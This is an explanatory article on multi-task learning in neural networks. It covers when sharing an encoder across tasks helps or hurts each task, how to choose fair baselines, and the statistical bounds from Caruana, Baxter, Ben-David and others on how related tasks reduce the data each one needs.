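# When training one network on several tasks helps or hurts each task

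## What it means for joint training to help or hurt a task

Multi-task learning trains one model on several prediction tasks at the same time. Engineers use it because running one model takes less compute than running several, and because what the model learns for one task sometimes makes it more accurate on another. Joint training can also make the model less accurate on a task than a separate model trained only on that task.

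Joint training can help one task and hurt another in the same network. Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, trained a network on 2.18 million battles from the online game World of Tanks. From a snapshot of a battle, the network makes ten predictions about one vehicle, including whether the vehicle will take damage in the next 15 to 90 seconds and whether its team will win. For comparison, they trained a separate network of the same design for each prediction. They scored the yes-or-no predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The joint network scored higher than the separate network on damage (0.795 versus 0.747) but lower on winning (0.821 versus 0.835). The paper gives no confidence intervals,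 so the small loss on winning could be partly chance.

### The architecture and Caruana's idea

Most studies of the subject use one architecture, known as hard parameter sharing. A shared encoder $f$, which usually holds most of the network's weights, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, the representation. Each task $t$ has a small output part of its own, a head $g_t$, which turns the representation into a prediction. Training adjusts all of these parts to minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' errors,

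$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \, \hat R_t(g_t \circ f),$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the average error on the training examples of task $t$ and the weight $\lambda_t$ sets how much that task counts. Each head receives corrections from its own task only. The encoder receives the sum of the corrections from all tasks, and every effect of one task on another passes through that sum.

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic account of why joint training can help. A finite set of examples is always consistent with more than one rule, so every learning method needs an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes it prefer some rules over others. Caruana proposed that the correct outputs of related tasks can supply this bias. A network trained to locate the edges of a road as well as choose a steering direction will tend to learn internal features that are useful for both. In a simulated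 version of that problem, a network trained on steering and eight extra tasks had a steering error of 0.058, against 0.069 for the best of several single-task networks of different sizes trained on the same road images.

Extra outputs might also help for simpler reasons, such as adding noise to training. To test this, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra tasks' correct outputs among the examples. This kept the outputs' overall distribution but destroyed their relation to the main task, and the benefit disappeared. Caruana also described several mechanisms behind the benefit. If two tasks depend on the same feature and their labels contain independent noise, the network can average over both sets of labels and estimate the feature better, as if it had more data. A feature may also be easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another. Once the network has learned the feature from the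 first task, it can use it for the second.

Caruana also found a hint of harm in a network that predicted what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Joint training cut the error at 8 metres from 0.183 to 0.165, but the error at 1 metre rose from 0.074 to 0.076, a difference that was not statistically significant. Caruana conjectured that hard tasks gain most, possibly at the expense of easy ones. The World of Tanks results do not fit that pattern well, since Peché and colleagues describe predicting the winner as an especially hard, long-term task, and it was one of the two tasks that joint training hurt.

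### Risk, excess risk and VC dimension

A task $t$ is a probability distribution $P_t$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a correct output $y$. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ says how bad the prediction $h(x)$ is; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population risk is the average loss over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk is the average over the $n_t$ training examples:

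$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat R_t(h) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Only the empirical risk is available during training. The population risk is what matters when the network is used, and researchers estimate it on test examples held out of training.

The hypothesis class $\mathcal H$ is the set of all functions that the learning method could return, such as every function that a given network computes for some setting of its weights. The excess risk compares a model with the best member of that class:

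$$\mathcal E_t(h) = R_t(h) - \inf_{h' \in \mathcal H} R_t(h').$$

Suppose 10% of a task's labels are random errors and the best function in the class is wrong 10% of the time. If a model is wrong 13% of the time, its excess risk is 3 percentage points, and no training method could remove the other 10 points.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no functions is. It is the largest $m$ for which the class can label some set of $m$ inputs in all $2^m$ possible ways. Straight lines in the plane can separate three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but they cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The more flexible the class, the more examples it takes before a low empirical risk is good evidence of a low population risk.

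### Four meanings of capacity

Writers on joint training often blame harm on a lack of capacity, and they mean different things by the word.

The VC dimension is a property of the set of functions and does not depend on training. Width is the length of the representation, which Wu, Zhang and Ré call capacity in *When Multi-Task Learning Works*. Parameter count, the number of adjustable weights, usually grows faster than width. In *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, Zhang, Hayes and Kanan made an image network eight times as wide, and its parameter count grew by a factor of about 64, from 29,000 to 1.85 million.

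The fourth meaning comes from information theory. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) and *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) limit how much information the representation $Z$ can retain about the input $X$. They require the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ to be at most $C$ bits.

One of these quantities can be small while another is large. The family of classifiers that output "yes" when $\sin(\omega x)$ is positive has a single parameter, $\omega$, but infinite VC dimension. An encoder with a billion parameters passes at most one bit if its output is one binary digit. A representation of width one can in principle carry any number of bits if its single number has enough decimal places. A result about one kind of capacity therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

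### Positive and negative transfer

Let $h_t^{\text{joint}}$ be the function that a jointly trained network computes for task $t$, and let $h_t^{\text{alone}}$ be the single-task baseline. Transfer to task $t$ is positive if $R_t(h_t^{\text{joint}}) < R_t(h_t^{\text{alone}})$ and negative if $R_t(h_t^{\text{joint}}) > R_t(h_t^{\text{alone}})$, whatever the cause of the difference.

A comparison of training with and without another task's data should use the same learning method on both sides. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) shows that if each side may use its best method, negative transfer never occurs, because the best method can always ignore the other task's data. If a mediocre method with that data is compared to the best method without it, the result can count as negative transfer even when the mediocre method makes no real use of the data. *Continuous Transfer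 Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment* (2020) therefore writes the condition with one algorithm $A$ on both sides, run once with the other task's data and once without.

Because the definition applies to one task at a time, an average can hide a loss. The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Task | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 78% | +8 |
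| B | 80% | 83% | +3 |
| C | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Average | 80% | 82% | +2 |

The average improves by two points, but task C makes 50% more errors than before. *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey of recommender systems, calls this pattern the seesaw phenomenon.

Many papers report the average *relative* change instead, as *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) does. If the baseline scores $u_t$ on task $t$ and the joint model scores $v_t$, the average change in per cent is

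$$\Delta = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t} s_t\left(\frac{v_t}{u_t}-1\right),$$

where the sign $s_t$ is $+1$ for measures where higher is better and $-1$ for measures where lower is better. For the invented table this comes to +3.2%. If one enters error rates instead of accuracies, the same predictions give −2.8%, because the rise from 10% to 15% errors on task C now counts as a 50% deterioration. The choice of units alone decides whether joint training "helped".

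Joint training can also help a task by one measure and hurt it by another. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict the electrical resistivity and hardness of alloys and whether an alloy forms a glass. Joint training with an added module for relations between tasks raised the share of glass-forming alloys that the network correctly identified from 0.617 to 0.722, but lowered the AUC for that task from 0.923 to 0.912. For hardness, the share of variance explained fell from 0.832 to 0.694.

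Zhang and colleagues compare the single-task and joint networks on individual test cases. Their interference score is the share of the single-task network's correct answers that the joint network gets wrong. Their transfer score is the share of the single-task network's mistakes that the joint network corrects. On one of their image datasets, the smallest joint networks were less accurate overall than the single-task networks but still corrected some mistakes, while the largest were more accurate overall but still made some new ones. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two single-task networks with different random starting weights would also disagree on some images.

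### Which baseline is fair

A comparison of joint and separate training should give each task the same labelled examples in both. In Caruana's road experiment, joint training added labels to the same images, while in Kang's data it also adds new inputs, because most alloys have only one measured property. Both comparisons are fair to the task being measured, but neither shows whether the same number of extra examples of that task would have helped more.

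Compute and parameters are harder to match, because one can match them per task or in total. In the World of Tanks comparison, the joint network and each of the ten separate networks have 6.3 million parameters, so the joint network is a tenth the size of the separate networks combined. The joint network trained for 96 minutes, while the separate networks took 147 minutes in total, or about 15 minutes each. The joint network therefore had less computing time than the separate networks combined, but over six times as much as the average separate network.

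*On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) matches total width instead. Its joint network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and each of its four single-task networks has layers of 64 and 32. The parameter counts still differ, because the joint network has 32,768 weights between its two hidden layers, while the four single-task networks have 8,192 in total.

The right baseline depends on the question. An engineer with a fixed memory budget should compare the joint network with single-task networks whose combined size equals its own. For testing whether sharing an encoder hurts a task, the better baseline is the same encoder trained on that task alone.

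Tuning matters as much as size. Caruana tried several sizes for the single-task road networks but only one for the joint network, which made the reported gain harder to achieve. Peché and colleagues used the same settings everywhere and acknowledge that they have not yet tuned the baselines separately, so their gain on damage might shrink. *NTKMTL* (2025) reports that earlier work on a benchmark of molecular properties used shared code that decayed the learning rate too quickly for training to finish. Better settings improved both single-task and joint models, and some joint methods rose markedly relative to the baseline while others did not.

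Jia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST*, compared single-task and joint training more carefully than most, tuning each single-task network and the joint network in separate searches of up to 400 trials. The networks monitored the plasma in a Chinese fusion device. Over fifteen random seeds, the mean AUC for predicting disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses, fell from 0.9674 with single-task training to 0.9647 with ordinary joint training. The mean AUC for recognising the plasma's confinement mode rose from 0.9918 to 0.9983. Both differences are small but several times the uncertainty in the means, so in this fair comparison joint training helped one task and hurt another in the same network.

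Joint training can appear to help or hurt a task depending on the baseline. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, trained a joint network to classify faults in jet engines and estimate their remaining life. On fault classification, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed faults and false alarms) of 83.4, compared with 75.8 for a plain single-task network. But the joint network also had a more elaborate encoder. When they gave a single-task network the same encoder, it scored 84.4, even though they allowed it only half as many passes through the data. The one-point gap is within the variation between random seeds, so this comparison shows no measurable effect on accuracy. The joint network did use fewer parameters, 471,973 against 922,597 for the two single-task networks.

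### Three possible causes of harm

Wu and colleagues trace negative transfer to the capacity of the shared part, to differences between the tasks' data, and to the way of training. The definitions above allow a more exact separation. For task $t$, let $h_t^*$ be the best function in the class. Let $\bar h_t$ be the function that the task gets from the network with the lowest weighted sum of *population* risks, $\hat h_t$ the one it gets from the network with the lowest weighted sum of *empirical* risks, and $\tilde h_t$ the one that training actually returns. Then

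$$R_t(\tilde h_t) - R_t(h_t^*) = \underbrace{R_t(\bar h_t) - R_t(h_t^*)}_{\text{capacity}} + \underbrace{R_t(\hat h_t) - R_t(\bar h_t)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{R_t(\tilde h_t) - R_t(\hat h_t)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The capacity term is the performance lost by sharing an encoder, even with unlimited data and perfect training. It is zero when one encoder can serve every task as well as an encoder of its own would, and it is always zero for a single-task baseline. Harm from this term is competition in the strict sense. In Khan's bit-budget example, $T$ tasks have independent labels and each needs $b$ bits about its own, so the representation must pass at least $Tb$ bits. With fewer, at least one task must do worse. Caruana found that performance often dropped when the shared layer was much smaller than the tasks' separate layers combined. But more capacity is not always better, since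 Wu and colleagues point out that a very large shared part can memorise each task separately, which removes both the interference and the benefit of sharing.

The data term can be positive or negative, because examples from another task can make the encoder's features more or less useful for task $t$, depending on how well the two tasks match. Wu and colleagues built a small case in which all tasks follow the same linear rule, yet a second task can still help or hurt the first depending on where the second task's inputs lie. A difference in the amount of data may also matter. Kang had 65 resistivity measurements for every hardness measurement, and joint training made hardness predictions worse even though the plain joint network had more layers and units than the network trained on hardness alone. This is evidence against a simple shortage of parameters, although the larger network may also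 have overfitted the 560 hardness training examples.

The optimisation term covers cases where better values for the same weights exist but training fails to find them. Tasks may require opposing updates to the encoder, or the network may learn them at such different speeds that no single stopping point suits them all. Caruana warned that joint training often hurts when researchers stop it at the wrong time.

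Changing the encoder size, the amount of data, or the training procedure one at a time can in principle separate the causes, but a single change tends to affect several of them. Jia and colleagues removed the harm in their fusion network by also training it to imitate groups of single-task networks. With the architecture held fixed, this raised the AUC for detecting a radiation pattern at the plasma's edge from about 0.984 to 0.994, compared with 0.991 for the single-task baseline. A network of that size could evidently serve all four tasks, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the original shortfall. But the single-task networks also supplied target outputs for recordings that no expert had labelled, so the remedy changed the data as well as the training procedure.

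## How related tasks reduce the number of examples each one needs

Joint training can help a task through the data term described in the previous section, because examples from other tasks can make the shared encoder more accurate than the task's own examples alone would. Statistical learning theory measures this effect by counting the examples a learning method needs before low training error is good evidence of low error on new data. In this section, capacity means VC dimension or, for linear models and threshold networks, the number of adjustable weights, which roughly tracks VC dimension.

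### The cost of a single task

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, starts from a standard result about one task. Let $D$ be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class and $n$ the number of training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of those examples, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(D \ln\frac{2en}{D} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

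Setting the square root equal to a tolerated gap $\varepsilon$ and ignoring constants and logarithms gives a requirement of about $D/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Doubling the VC dimension $D$ doubles the number of examples, and halving the gap quadruples it. When some function in the class makes no errors, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ falls to roughly $1/\varepsilon$. The result holds for every distribution of data, including the least favourable, so it usually overestimates the number of examples needed for a particular one.

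### Baxter's bound for several tasks

Suppose there are $T$ tasks with $n$ examples each. For a fixed encoder, the functions that a head can compute from the encoder's representation form a fairly small hypothesis class. Each encoder gives a different class, and Baxter calls the collection of these classes a hypothesis space family, $\mathbb H$. Joint training picks one class from the family and one function from that class for each task.

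Baxter generalises the VC dimension to measure how flexible this arrangement is. The definition uses a table of inputs with one row for each of the $T$ tasks and $n$ columns. Choosing an encoder and one head per row fixes a yes-or-no label for every cell. The generalised dimension $d_{\mathbb H}(T)$ is the largest $n$ for which the family can label some table in all $2^{Tn}$ possible ways. For a single task, it is the ordinary VC dimension of the encoder and head together.

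A counting argument shows why this number falls as tasks are added. Suppose the encoder has $2^a$ possible settings and each head has $2^b$. The network can then produce at most $2^{a+bT}$ different labellings, so it can produce all $2^{Tn}$ only if

$$n \le \frac{a}{T} + b.$$

Each extra task adds $n$ labels to fit but only $b$ bits of freedom to fit them with, because all tasks share the encoder's $a$ bits. The network therefore has less freedom per task, which makes it harder to fit the training labels by accident. With $a = 1000$ and $b = 10$, the ceiling on examples per task is 1,010 for one task, 110 for ten tasks and 20 for a hundred.

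Baxter proved that the average population risk over the tasks exceeds the average training error by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each task has

$$n \ge \frac{88}{\varepsilon^2}\left[2\,d_{\mathbb H}(T)\ln\frac{22}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right]$$

examples. For networks of threshold units whose encoder has $W$ weights and outputs $k$ features, $d_{\mathbb H}(T)$ is about $W/T + k + 1$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. This amounts to counting weights. The joint network has $W + T(k+1)$ of them, the total number of examples has to grow in proportion, and each task supplies a share of $1/T$. With 100,000 encoder weights and 50 features, the figure falls from about 100,000 for one task to 151 for a thousand.

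Baxter also proved a converse. If each task has fewer examples than a certain multiple of $d_{\mathbb H}(T)/\varepsilon^2$, then for every learning algorithm there is some set of tasks on which its average error may well exceed the best achievable by more than $\varepsilon$. So in the worst case, the generalised dimension is the right measure of how much data the tasks need. But the constants in the two results differ by a factor of about 100,000, so the results show how the need for data scales rather than how much data to collect.

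Adding tasks never increases $d_{\mathbb H}(T)$. If the family can label a whole table in every possible way, it can do the same for the first row, so $d_{\mathbb H}(T) \le d_{\mathbb H}(1)$. In *Model Zoo*, a paper about learning tasks one after another, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) conclude that training on several tasks together "cannot be worse" if the goal is a low average risk.

Baxter describes this result as an upper bound on the number of examples, and a lower upper bound does not imply a lower error. The bound also limits only the gap between training error and population risk. If no encoder suits all the tasks, the training error stays high, and more data will not reduce it. The guarantee also covers only the average across tasks, so the error on one task can still be high.

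### Tasks that are transformations of one another

Ben-David and Schuller (2003), in *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning*, obtained a guarantee for each task by assuming that the tasks were much more closely related. Ben-David and Borbely (2008), in *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees*, described the same approach, which defines relatedness as similarity between the distributions that generate the examples.

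In this model, each task's inputs are a transformed version of another task's inputs, and the labels stay the same. Suppose four cameras photograph the same kinds of object, but each is rotated by a different multiple of 90 degrees. Let $F$ be the set of transformations $\varphi$ that can relate two tasks, here rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Drawing a pair $(x, y)$ from task $i$ and replacing $x$ with $\varphi(x)$ gives an example of task $j$. $F$ must be a group, so that combining two transformations or undoing one gives a transformation that is also in $F$. The hypothesis class must also be closed under $F$, meaning that if it contains $h$, it also contains $h \circ \varphi$ for every $\varphi$ in $F$, where $h \circ \varphi$ is the function that transforms the input and then applies $h$.

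The orbit of a function $h$ is the set of all its transformed versions,

$$[h]_F = \{h \circ \varphi : \varphi \in F\}.$$

In the camera example, applying one classifier to the picture after each of the four rotations gives an orbit of at most four classifiers.

Learning takes place in two stages, as Ramesh and Chaudhari describe. The first stage uses the data of all tasks to choose an orbit. It looks for a function whose orbit contains, for each task, some member with a low training error. This takes about $d_{\mathbb H}(T)/\varepsilon^2$ examples per task, where the family $\mathbb H$ is now the collection of orbits. The second stage uses only the data of the task of interest to choose one member of that orbit. It takes about $d_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest VC dimension of any orbit. In the camera example $d_{\max}$ is at most 2, because four classifiers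 cannot label three pictures in all eight ways. In general,

$$d_{\max} \le d_{\mathbb H}(T+1) \le d_{\mathbb H}(T) \le D.$$

The guarantee covers every task because an orbit is equally good for all of them. If task $j$ applies $\varphi$ to the inputs of task $i$, then a classifier $h'$ has the same risk on task $j$ as $h' \circ \varphi$ has on task $i$:

$$R_j(h') = R_i(h' \circ \varphi).$$

Both classifiers belong to the same orbit, so the lowest risks achievable within that orbit are equal for the two tasks. A bound on their average is therefore also a bound for each task. *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* likewise contrasts Baxter's bound on the average with Ben-David and Schuller's tighter bounds for each task.

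The saving can be very large when $F$ is finite. Once $T/\log T$ reaches $D$,

$$d_{\mathbb H}(T) \le 2\log|F|.$$

The counting argument from Baxter's bound explains why each related task needs fewer examples. All tasks share the choice of the original function, which accounts for most of the VC dimension, and each task adds only the choice of a transformation, which takes $\log|F|$ bits. With $D = 1000$ and four rotations, the generalised dimension is at most 4 (using base-2 logarithms).

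However, reaching that figure takes about 14,000 tasks. Ramesh and Chaudhari note that the number of tasks needed grows almost in proportion to $D$, so someone with only a few tasks should use a small model. They add that if the transformations are numerous and complex, $d_{\max}$ can be as large as $D$, and joint training then brings no statistical benefit but does no harm. The theoretical model's main limitation is that it requires exact transformations from a set known in advance, and few real collections of tasks meet this requirement.

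### One cost for the encoder, another for the heads

Sharing an encoder is a looser relation than being a transformation of the same task, and it is closer to what engineers assume when they build a joint network. Bounds for this case generally have two parts. In simplified form, the ratio of what the network has to learn to the data available for learning it is

$$\frac{C_{\text{enc}}}{nT} + \frac{C_{\text{head}}}{n},$$

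where $C_{\text{enc}}$ and $C_{\text{head}}$ measure the complexity of the encoder and of one head. All $nT$ examples help to determine the encoder, but only a task's own $n$ examples help to determine its head. Baxter's $W/T + k + 1$ has this form. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (2015), by Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, quantifies the advantage over learning each task independently. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, showed that learning the encoder takes a total of about $C_{\text{enc}} + T\,C_{\text{head}}$ examples, provided that the tasks are diverse in a sense explained below.

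For linear encoders, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, worked out the cost up to a constant factor. Their encoder multiplies an input of $d$ numbers by a matrix to produce $k$ features, and each head answers "yes" when a weighted sum of those features passes a threshold. The VC dimension of the joint network, counted over all tasks together, is

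$$\begin{cases} T(d+1) & \text{if } T \le k,\\ \Theta(dk + kT) & \text{if } T > k,\end{cases}$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". When there are no more tasks than features, sharing the encoder saves nothing. The encoder can reserve one feature for each task and set that feature to whatever weighted sum of inputs the task needs, so sharing it places no restriction on the tasks. Only when tasks outnumber features do they constrain one another. The requirement per task is then about $(dk/T + k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

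If $d = 1000$, $k = 5$, each task has 200 examples, and we ignore all constants, a task trained alone has 1,000 weights to learn from 200 examples, a ratio of 5. With 100 tasks, the ratio is $5000/20{,}000 = 0.25$ for the encoder plus $5/200 = 0.025$ for the head, a total of 0.275.

| Number of tasks | Weights to learn per task | Ratio with 200 examples per task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 1,000 | 5 |
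| 10 | 505 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 55 | 0.275 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0.025 |

In classification, this ratio corresponds to $\varepsilon^2$ in general and to roughly $\varepsilon$ when an error-free solution exists. A ratio of 5 gives no useful guarantee, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Trained alone, the task would need about 3,600 examples instead of 200 to reach a ratio of 0.275. Adding tasks cannot bring the ratio below 0.025, because each task has to learn its own head from its own data.

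### Why the tasks must be diverse

An encoder that works well on average across the training tasks may not suit a particular task. To reuse the encoder on a new task, Tripuraneni and colleagues require the training tasks to be diverse, which roughly means that any encoder that works well for the training tasks must also work well for the new one.

With linear heads one can state the condition exactly. Let $a_t$ be the list of $k$ weights that task $t$ gives to the shared features. The training data carry information about a feature only if some task uses it, so the vectors $a_1, \dots, a_T$ must between them cover all $k$ directions. The smallest eigenvalue $\nu$ of the matrix

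$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t a_t^{\top}$$

measures how evenly they do so. If $\nu = 0$, at least one direction of the representation has had no effect on any label, and a new task that depends on that direction gains nothing there. If $\nu$ is small but positive, an encoder error that barely affects the training tasks can have an effect on the new task larger by a factor of up to about $1/\nu$.

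A lack of diversity can also keep one of the training tasks from benefiting from the others. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* (Bairaktari, Blanc and colleagues, 2022) considers a group of tasks that together depend on $k$ of the $d$ input features. All tasks but one use the same single feature, and the remaining task uses the other $k-1$. Only that task's own data carry information about its features, so it needs as many examples as it would alone. The average error over all tasks can still be low.

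Baxter's theory also covers new tasks, assuming they come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The upper bound on the number of training tasks needed grows in proportion to $W$, the number of encoder weights, but experience suggests that far fewer are enough. Baxter cites an experiment in which features with several hundred thousand weights, trained on 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 characters not used in training.

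Learning a good encoder can take less data per task than learning a good head. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that $k+2$ examples per task are enough to find a linear encoder, if there are enough tasks and some encoder allows an error-free head for every task. With $k+1$ examples it is impossible, because some head can fit almost any $k+1$ labelled points perfectly, so the data can't rule out any encoder. Their method picks the encoder that leaves the fewest tasks with examples no head can fit perfectly.

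In the simplest case, there is one feature, and each task labels an input "yes" when that feature is above the task's own threshold. An encoder is then equivalent to a ranking of all inputs. Two examples from the same task contradict the ranking if the "no" example ranks above the "yes" example. One such pair gives almost no information about the task's threshold, but pairs from many tasks can determine the ranking. With $k$ features, the bound on the number of tasks grows exponentially with $k$ and soon becomes impractical. For $d = 1000$, $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is around $10^{14}$ tasks, even with the constants dropped. Each task still needs about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples to fit an accurate head.

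### Finding the shared features can be computationally hard

All these bounds apply to the number of examples, not to computing time. They assume that training finds the best encoder for the data, but finding it may take too long to be feasible. Bairaktari and colleagues studied this problem for inputs made of $d$ binary features, of which only $k$ matter to any task.

There is an efficient algorithm for one class of tasks. Each task takes a weighted sum of the $k$ relevant features out of $d$ and answers according to its sign. The sum always stays at least a margin $\gamma$ away from zero, relative to the size of the weights, so at least one feature is noticeably correlated with the label. The algorithm extends AdaBoost, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one, by choosing weak predictors that do better than chance on average over all tasks. A task trained alone needs about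 $k \log d$ examples, but when at least about $\log d$ tasks are trained jointly, the number per task depends on $k$ and $\gamma$ but not on $d$.

Other classes of tasks are probably much harder. A sparse parity outputs "yes" when an odd number of $k$ particular features, out of $d$ in total, are on. If the inputs are uniformly random, a smaller group of features gives no information about the answer. Exhaustive search needs only about $k\log d$ examples, but the best known fast algorithms need about $d^{\,1-1/k}$. With a million features and $k = 5$, exhaustive search needs about 100 examples and the fast algorithms need about 63,000.

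Assuming that no fast algorithm can do much better on parities, Bairaktari and colleagues constructed a related class of tasks. A fast algorithm can learn any one of these tasks from few examples. To learn many of them jointly, an exponentially slow algorithm needs only about $k \log d$ examples in total, but every fast algorithm needs about $d^{\,1-1/k}$ once there are at least about $\log d$ tasks.

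In the previous section's terms, this is a failure of optimisation, because a good encoder exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but training cannot find it in reasonable time. The result relies on an unproved assumption and an artificial class of tasks, so ordinary networks may not face this obstacle on ordinary data. Still, it shows that joint training is not guaranteed to help, even when it needs fewer examples per task in principle.

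### When the benefit fades

The bounds above describe worst cases. Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, calculated the average case instead. Gaussian process regression starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it as examples arrive. In their simplest model with many tasks, the function for task $t$ is

$$f_t(x) = \sqrt{\rho}\,u(x) + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_t(x),$$

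where $u$ is common to all tasks, $v_t$ belongs to task $t$ alone, and all these functions have variance 1. Any two tasks then have correlation $\rho$. These tasks are similar but not identical, and no amount of data about other tasks gives any information about $v_t$.

This limits what a task can gain without data of its own. If one other task is known perfectly, the squared error on the task of interest can fall from 1 to $1-\rho^2$. If very many other tasks are known perfectly, it can fall to $1-\rho$, because their individual parts average out and leave $u$. For $\rho = 0.9$, the two limits are 0.19 and 0.10.

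With many tasks, learning therefore has two phases. In the first, the error on every task falls towards a plateau at $1-\rho$, even though most tasks have no examples yet. In the second, the model learns the part $v_t$ specific to each task from that task's own data, and the total number of examples this requires is proportional to the number of tasks. Ashton and Sollich derived these learning curves with an approximation and checked them against simulations. With 200 tasks and $\rho^2 = 0.8$, the simulated curve bends near the predicted plateau of 0.106.

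Once each task has ample data, the remaining benefit depends on how smooth the functions are. Suppose they have $r$ derivatives and a one-dimensional input. With many tasks, Ashton and Sollich's formula implies that joint learning multiplies the single-task error by

$$(1-\rho)^{1/(2r+2)}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, this factor is 0.32 for rough functions with no derivatives, 0.56 for functions with one derivative and 0.79 for functions with four. It tends to 1 for infinitely smooth functions, which means there is no benefit unless the tasks are perfectly correlated, a result Ashton and Sollich call "asymptotic uselessness".

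Other tasks add little when a task has plenty of data and its function is smooth, because a smooth function is a sum of components whose typical sizes fall off very quickly. The task's own data can already estimate all the large components, with errors that depend on the noise and the number of examples rather than on prior knowledge. Information from other tasks matters only for components near the limit of what the data can resolve, and a smooth function has few of those. In simulations of two tasks with 500 examples in total, the effect was somewhat weaker than the approximation predicted.

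In this model, data from other tasks never hurts on average, because the learner knows the true correlation between tasks and weights each example correctly. In real training, the learner has to estimate or guess how the tasks are related, and the data alone is not always enough to determine this.

By contrast, when the tasks share exactly the same encoder, joint training with 100 tasks reduces the ratio in the linear example by a factor of 18, however many examples each task has. With 200,000 examples per task, though, the ratio falls from 0.005 to 0.000275, a difference that may no longer matter in practice.

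If the tasks' ideal encoders are only similar, the comparison can reverse. Let $\eta$ be the average increase in risk from using the best common encoder instead of the best encoder for each task, which is the capacity term from the previous section. With constants dropped, the excess risks in the linear example are about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1000}{n}} \;\text{ alone} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta + \sqrt{\frac{55}{n}} \;\text{ jointly.}$$

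With little data, the reduction from 1,000 to 55 outweighs a small $\eta$, but $\eta$ does not shrink as data accumulate. If $\eta = 0.1$, the two expressions are equal at about 59,000 examples per task, and beyond that the expression for training each task alone is smaller. A wider encoder would lower $\eta$ but add more weights to learn.

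## How tasks compete inside a model of fixed size

The linear example in the previous section included a penalty, $\eta$, for making tasks share an encoder. Ramesh and Chaudhari trace it to the limited size of the hypothesis class. They argue that when one function has to serve several tasks, the tasks compete for capacity, and adding one can make the model worse at another. Their theorem measures capacity by VC dimension, while most experiments on the question vary width or parameter count.

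### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, introduced the transfer exponent to measure how well success on one task carries over to another. Ramesh and Chaudhari use a version that allows the two tasks to have different best functions. Let $h_i^*$ be the best function in the class for task $i$. The transfer exponent from task $i$ to task $j$ is the smallest number $\rho_{ij}$ for which every function $h$ in the class satisfies

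$$\mathcal E_j(h) \le \mathcal E_j(h_i^*) + c\,\mathcal E_i(h)^{1/\rho_{ij}},$$

where $c \ge 1$ is a constant that does not depend on the tasks. The first term on the right is the excess risk on task $j$ that may remain even after the model has learned task $i$ perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets better at task $i$, and the exponent determines how fast. If the excess risk on task $i$ is 0.0001 and $c = 1$, the second term is 0.0001 for an exponent of 1, 0.01 for an exponent of 2 and 0.1 for an exponent of 4.

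The exponent from one task to another can differ from the exponent in the reverse direction. Hanneke and Kpotufe illustrate this with classifiers that answer "yes" when a number is above a threshold. Suppose the correct threshold is 0 for two tasks, A and B. Task A's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Task B's inputs have the same density below 0, but above 0 the density at $x$ is $x$, so few inputs lie just above 0. A classifier with its threshold at $t > 0$ is wrong on a fraction $t/2$ of task A's inputs but only $t^2/2$ of task B's.

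An excess risk of 1% on task A therefore guarantees at most 1% on task B, and the exponent from A to B is 1. In the other direction, a threshold of 0.02 gives an excess risk of 1% on A but only 0.02% on B. Guaranteeing 1% on A therefore requires an excess risk on B that is one-fiftieth as large, and the exponent from B to A is 2. A symmetric measure of distance between tasks cannot capture this difference.

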